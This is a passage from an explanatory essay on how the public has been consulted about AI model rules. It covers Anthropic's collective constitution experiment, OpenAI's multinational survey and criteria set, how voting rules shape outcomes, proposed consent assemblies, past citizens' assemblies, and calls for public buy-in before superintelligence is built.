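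People who are not yet born can't take part either. Large decisions also influence who will be born, so which future people are affected depends on the result of the vote, an extreme form of Goodin's problem. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016 to advise public bodies on the long-term effects of what they do. A commissioner can draw attention to future people's interests but can't ask them what they want. This matters far more for irreversible decisions. It may not matter much for chatbot rules, because a company can rewrite them every year and people born later can press for changes.

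### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, trained what they believed was the first language model based on principles collected from the public (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They used Anthropic's existing training method, Constitutional AI, in which the developer writes a list of principles called a constitution. The model produces pairs of answers, an AI judge picks the answer in each pair that better fits one of the principles, and further training makes answers like the chosen ones more likely.

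A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region but not by race, which the company did not track. The team also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public. Many of those people would be affected by chatbots without using them.

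Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The team wrote the first 21 statements, and participants could add their own after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They also removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because chatbots at the time had no way to report anything. AI agents can now send emails, and developers have since had to decide whether they should report illegal activity.

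The team did not simply pick the statements with the most votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one roughly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score, called its *group-aware consensus*, was the share of the first group likely to agree multiplied by the share of the second:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one like a statement, about 63% of all participants support it. That is enough to win an ordinary vote, but the statement scores only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A statement that 86% of each group likes scores 0.74. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. That put the cut-off at 0.723, the score of a statement that 85% of each group likes.

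*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". This understates the smaller group's protection, since that group could block any statement it strongly disliked. But a minority had that protection only if it was large and united enough for the software to identify it as a group. A statement that divides the groups never enters the constitution, so the model gets no public instruction on the questions people disagree about most.

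Finally, the team merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

### What the public constitution changed

The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, so any real differences between the models come from the constitutions.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
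|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Resemblance to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | Higher for every political group |

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on being easy to understand, and it included a principle favoring answers that suit people with disabilities. The public model showed a comparatively large drop in disability bias. When the team asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

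Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. They rated Anthropic's version slightly more harmless, by 22 Elo points, which means they would prefer it in about 53% of comparisons.

The model trained on the public's principles resembled the public less in its political opinions. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions. People evidently wanted an impartial chatbot more than one that shared their views, so comparing a model's opinions with voters' opinions is a poor test of whether it respects their wishes.

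The experiment did not measure whether the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted more than a year later that nobody had investigated this for models trained with constitutions. The participants also voted on each principle separately, so they gave no guidance on what the model should do when two principles conflict, such as honesty and kindness.

In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from this research, about disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The constitution it announced in January 2026 is a different kind of document, an 84-page text meant to instil good judgment and character (Sibarium, 2026, *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*). Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee, says he helped write it (*Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, 2026). It would be hard to assemble 84 pages of connected reasoning from one-line statements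 that members of the public had voted on.

### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes the results of a fuller exercise, with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. A third lived in the United States, and others lived in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. They all had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

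OpenAI asked these participants to judge examples instead of writing principles. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI chose the prompts, and AI models wrote the answers, three of which represented different views of the ideal reply. Another model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

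The 80% figure does not mean that the public supports 80% of the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so its rankings may have matched participants' preferences for reasons unrelated to the document. Participants also saw only the situations OpenAI had selected.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal review decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, gives the main examples:

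| Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|
| State clearly that models may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns | Adopted |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI had done more research and product work |

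The adopted change clarified an existing rule, while the other two would have given users something new. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for verified adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). The survey may have contributed to this, but rival companies had already introduced sexually explicit features. OpenAI has kept its position on tailored political messages. Its *Political campaigning restrictions* forbids campaigns from using its tools for messages aimed at individuals or segments of voters, even if a person checks them first.

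There is a good case for that refusal, because the participants judged each answer as a reply to one user and didn't consider what would happen if thousands of campaigns made the same request. The voters who would receive the messages are also affected, and few of them would be writing the prompts. But if a company can overrule the public whenever it has a good reason, the public is advising the company rather than giving it permission. OpenAI also didn't ask the participants whether its final proposals reflected what they had meant.

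In January 2026, OpenAI continued the work by publishing about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). Participants in the same study had written or rated these criteria, some of which conflict. For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, one criterion is that the model should take a clear side, and another is that it should give arguments on both. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria for each prompt, and the researchers say it often reflects the dominant views in the group.

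In a test of the criteria with 982 people, including 297 newcomers from 31 countries, participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The scores were better at predicting the group's combined ranking, matching about three comparisons in four. They are therefore a reasonable guide to such a group's average preferences but a weak guide to any one member's. In March 2026, OpenAI said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in collective alignment.

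### How the voting rule can pick the winner

Each of these projects had to combine people's views somehow, and the method can decide the outcome. Imagine a survey about how a chatbot should answer medical questions. It could answer them in full, give general information only, or refer every question to a doctor. The public falls into three groups:

| Group | Share | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
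|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 40% | Full answers | General information | Referral |
| Sceptics | 35% | Referral | General information | Full answers |
| Moderates | 25% | General information | Referral | Full answers |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the chatbot gives full answers, which 40% chose first. If the organisers instead drop the option with the fewest first choices, general information, and hold a second round, the moderates switch to referral, which beats full answers by 60 to 40. If people vote on each pair of options separately, general information wins, beating full answers by 60 to 40 and referral by 65 to 35. Each option therefore wins under a rule that real elections or committees use, even though people's preferences stay the same.

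General information seems the fairest result here because a majority prefers it to either alternative. But an option like that doesn't always exist. Suppose the sceptics ranked general information first, referral second and full answers last, and the moderates ranked referral first, full answers second and general information last. Full answers would then beat general information by 65 to 35, general information would beat referral by 75 to 25, and referral would beat full answers by 60 to 40. Whichever option the company chose, a majority would prefer a different one.

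The Anthropic project's formula counts agreement instead of rankings. In the table above, if people agree with both their first and second choices, general information scores 1 and the other options score 0. If they agree only with their first choice, every option scores 0. The constitution would then have no principle on medical questions, and the developer would decide.

The number of groups matters as well. With two groups, a statement needs 85% support in each to reach 0.723. With 20 groups it would need 98.4% in each, since

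0.984^20 ≈ 0.72.

A worldwide version with a group for each country would come close to giving every country a veto. Even if each country were unlikely to object to a proposal, at least one probably would, just as when 1,000 people must agree unanimously.

Hitzig and colleagues' scoring rule also involves a choice of this kind. In the full version, each criterion counts for its average rating, from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average therefore counts for 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion rated only by the participant who wrote it, at 10, also counts for 10. Someone had to decide to give that participant as much influence as sixteen people with a milder opinion, which may be right if the subject matters much more to her.

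The researchers say there is no single correct way to combine preferences, and suggest reporting results under different weightings where people disagree. Organisers could also commit to one rule for combining votes before they see any. Otherwise a company could pick whichever defensible rule produced the answer it wanted.

### A design for consent assemblies

Neither company's exercise was a full mini-public, because neither let participants discuss the questions with one another. Kyi and colleagues propose consent assemblies that would include such discussion. They imagined how an assembly might work and had an outside expert review two fictional cases, but left testing to future research.

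A regulator or a company would ask for an assembly on one purpose, such as training image generators on photographs people had uploaded. In an ordinary mini-public, organisers invite 10,000 to 30,000 randomly chosen people, then draw 30 to 200 members by lottery from those who volunteer, so that the group resembles the population. Kyi and colleagues would also balance the membership by attitudes to privacy and hold separate assemblies for groups that face particular risks. Members would hear from the companies and independent lawyers and engineers, then discuss the request with a neutral facilitator.

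An assembly could accept the request, reject it, or accept it with conditions, such as a limit on how long a company keeps the data. In one of the fictional cases, members let websites collect data to improve their design but not to experiment on users with advertisements. In the other, they refused to let a start-up train on old photographs because the people who uploaded them couldn't have foreseen that use. An assembly with new members would meet when the technology or the law changed.

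The assembly's decision would apply by default to everyone in the country or region, and companies could be required to follow it. Kyi and colleagues suggest several legal forms, including a code of conduct under the GDPR and, eventually, a new legal ground for processing data. Individuals could opt out, but the assembly's decision would matter much more to the wedding guest in someone else's album, because a refusal by the assembly would protect him even if he never heard of it. Nobody could opt out of an assembly's decision about how a chatbot answers other people.

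Only recommendations with at least 75% support would go forward. If 60% of members wanted to forbid a use, the existing rule would presumably stay, and under an opt-out law companies could continue that use. Such cases may be rare. Kyi and colleagues cite a study of past mini-publics in which 90% of proposals had more than 70% support, though members may drop the most divisive ideas before the final vote.

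Recruitment is a bigger worry. If organisers invite 20,000 people and 4% volunteer, they choose the assembly from 800 people who were willing to give up several weekends. The lottery can correct for age or education, but not for whatever made those 800 volunteer.

### What citizens' assemblies have achieved

The best-known example is Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, which had 99 randomly selected members and a judge as chair. At the time, the constitution banned abortion in almost all cases. After five weekends of evidence and discussion, 64% of members voted to make abortion legal for any reason. A parliamentary committee studied the assembly's report, the government called a referendum, and 66% of voters approved removing the ban in May 2018. Politicians had avoided the subject for decades, and the assembly showed them that a change might have public support.

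A later Irish assembly, on gender equality, recommended changing what the constitution says about family and care. In March 2024 voters rejected both of the resulting amendments by large margins. The government had altered the wording, so the vote was an imperfect test of the assembly's judgment. Still, if the assembly's approval had been enough to change the constitution, the government would have adopted two amendments that most voters opposed.

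France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had less success. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter". The convention's 150 members made 149 proposals in 2020, but Macron immediately rejected three, and the government and parliament weakened or dropped many others.

Taiwan has used the method to address fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used deepfakes of celebrities. In 2024 its digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 random phone numbers and brought together about 450 people online to discuss the problem. That July parliament passed a law requiring platforms to verify who pays for their advertisements. Tang has continued to promote such assemblies, including in an October 2026 interview with Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*.

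In Ireland and Taiwan, the members' recommendations went to elected politicians who could turn them into law, and in Ireland every voter could vote on the final decision. The participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's projects gave their views to the company that had recruited them.

### Public support for superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would stay in place until there was both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed modern AI. The statement would in effect require the public as a whole to opt in, but it doesn't define the public,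 specify how much support is needed or name anyone to measure it.

An opinion poll would be the cheapest method. The institute's own poll of 2,000 American adults found that 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or wanted none at all, and 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. That is good evidence that the American public had not agreed at the time. Relying on a poll to prove that people had agreed would be riskier, because few respondents will have thought about the subject for long and the result can depend heavily on the question, as it did in the surveys about emergency trials.

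A national referendum would allow a longer debate, but voters in one country would accept a risk on behalf of people everywhere else. Goodin's reasoning implies that everyone in the world should have a say. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both governments and AI companies. A 2021 global assembly on climate change is a small precedent. Its organisers used a map of population density to choose 100 places at random, and local groups then recruited candidates in each one. This method largely avoids the need for a list of the world's people.

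Governments might not obey such an assembly. If it had 1,000 seats allocated by population, the United States would get about 41 and India and China together about 350. An American government that believed it was ahead in AI would have little reason to accept the result, and a Chinese government might not let its members speak freely.

The Irish sequence suggests a more plausible procedure. A global assembly could hear the evidence and draft a precise question, including what developers would have to prove and how permission could be withdrawn. Each country able to build superintelligence, or willing to host it, would then put that question to its own voters or parliament. The organisers would have to set the threshold for approval beforehand. Otherwise, developers would cite a 55% vote in favour in one country while their opponents cited ten others that had voted no. Countries without free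 elections could not provide credible evidence of consent, and this procedure does not solve that problem.

A ban also affects people who never agreed to it, such as a patient whose disease a more capable AI might have helped to cure. Supporters can reply that a later generation could still build a postponed technology but could not undo a catastrophe. This is a strong argument on behalf of future people, because a ban leaves the choice open to them. The argument is weaker for the patient, who may not live to see the ban lifted.

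### Advice that a company can ignore

Critics object that these exercises give companies legitimacy without giving the public any power. The company chooses the participants, the questions and the voting rule, and then decides which answers to adopt. It can then say that it consulted people around the world. OpenAI writes that increasing legitimacy was a key goal of its project, but admits that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough of it. Huang and colleagues were also wary of invoking "democratic legitimacy or public will" and declined to claim that their participants spoke for the American public.

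One reply is that published advice is harder to ignore than private advice. Anthropic and OpenAI both released their participants' data, and OpenAI disclosed some of the requests it had refused. Journalists and politicians can now ask why, which they could not have done if OpenAI had consulted only its own staff. The input also had some effect, since the public constitution measurably reduced bias and one of its ideas reached a commercial model. This is a fair defence of the exercises as research, but it doesn't make them a form of consent, because people had no way to refuse what the companies decided.

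Governments could try to give the public real power by law, but Frazier (2026) points out in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that in the United States, rules about the contents of AI constitutions run into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *Living constitutions* (2026) instead proposes that the public help draft, test and revise the constitutions of models developed for a state. It argues that such a project has "a democratic legitimacy that commercially developed AI cannot claim". That is plausible for citizens who can vote the government out, but less so for foreigners affected by the model. Most people would probably keep using commercial chatbots anyway.

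A company could also limit its own discretion by letting an outside body choose the questions and promising in advance to adopt any proposal above a set level of support, unless independent reviewers found a serious danger. It would have to publish its reasons for each refusal, as governments often do when they turn down an assembly's recommendation. Neither Huang and colleagues nor OpenAI report a promise of this kind. The company would give up little by making one on questions of tone or political balance, where it has no special knowledge of what people should want. On dangerous capabilities, the company may know things it can't safely tell 1,000 participants, so the reviewers would need access to its evidence and enough independence to rule against it.
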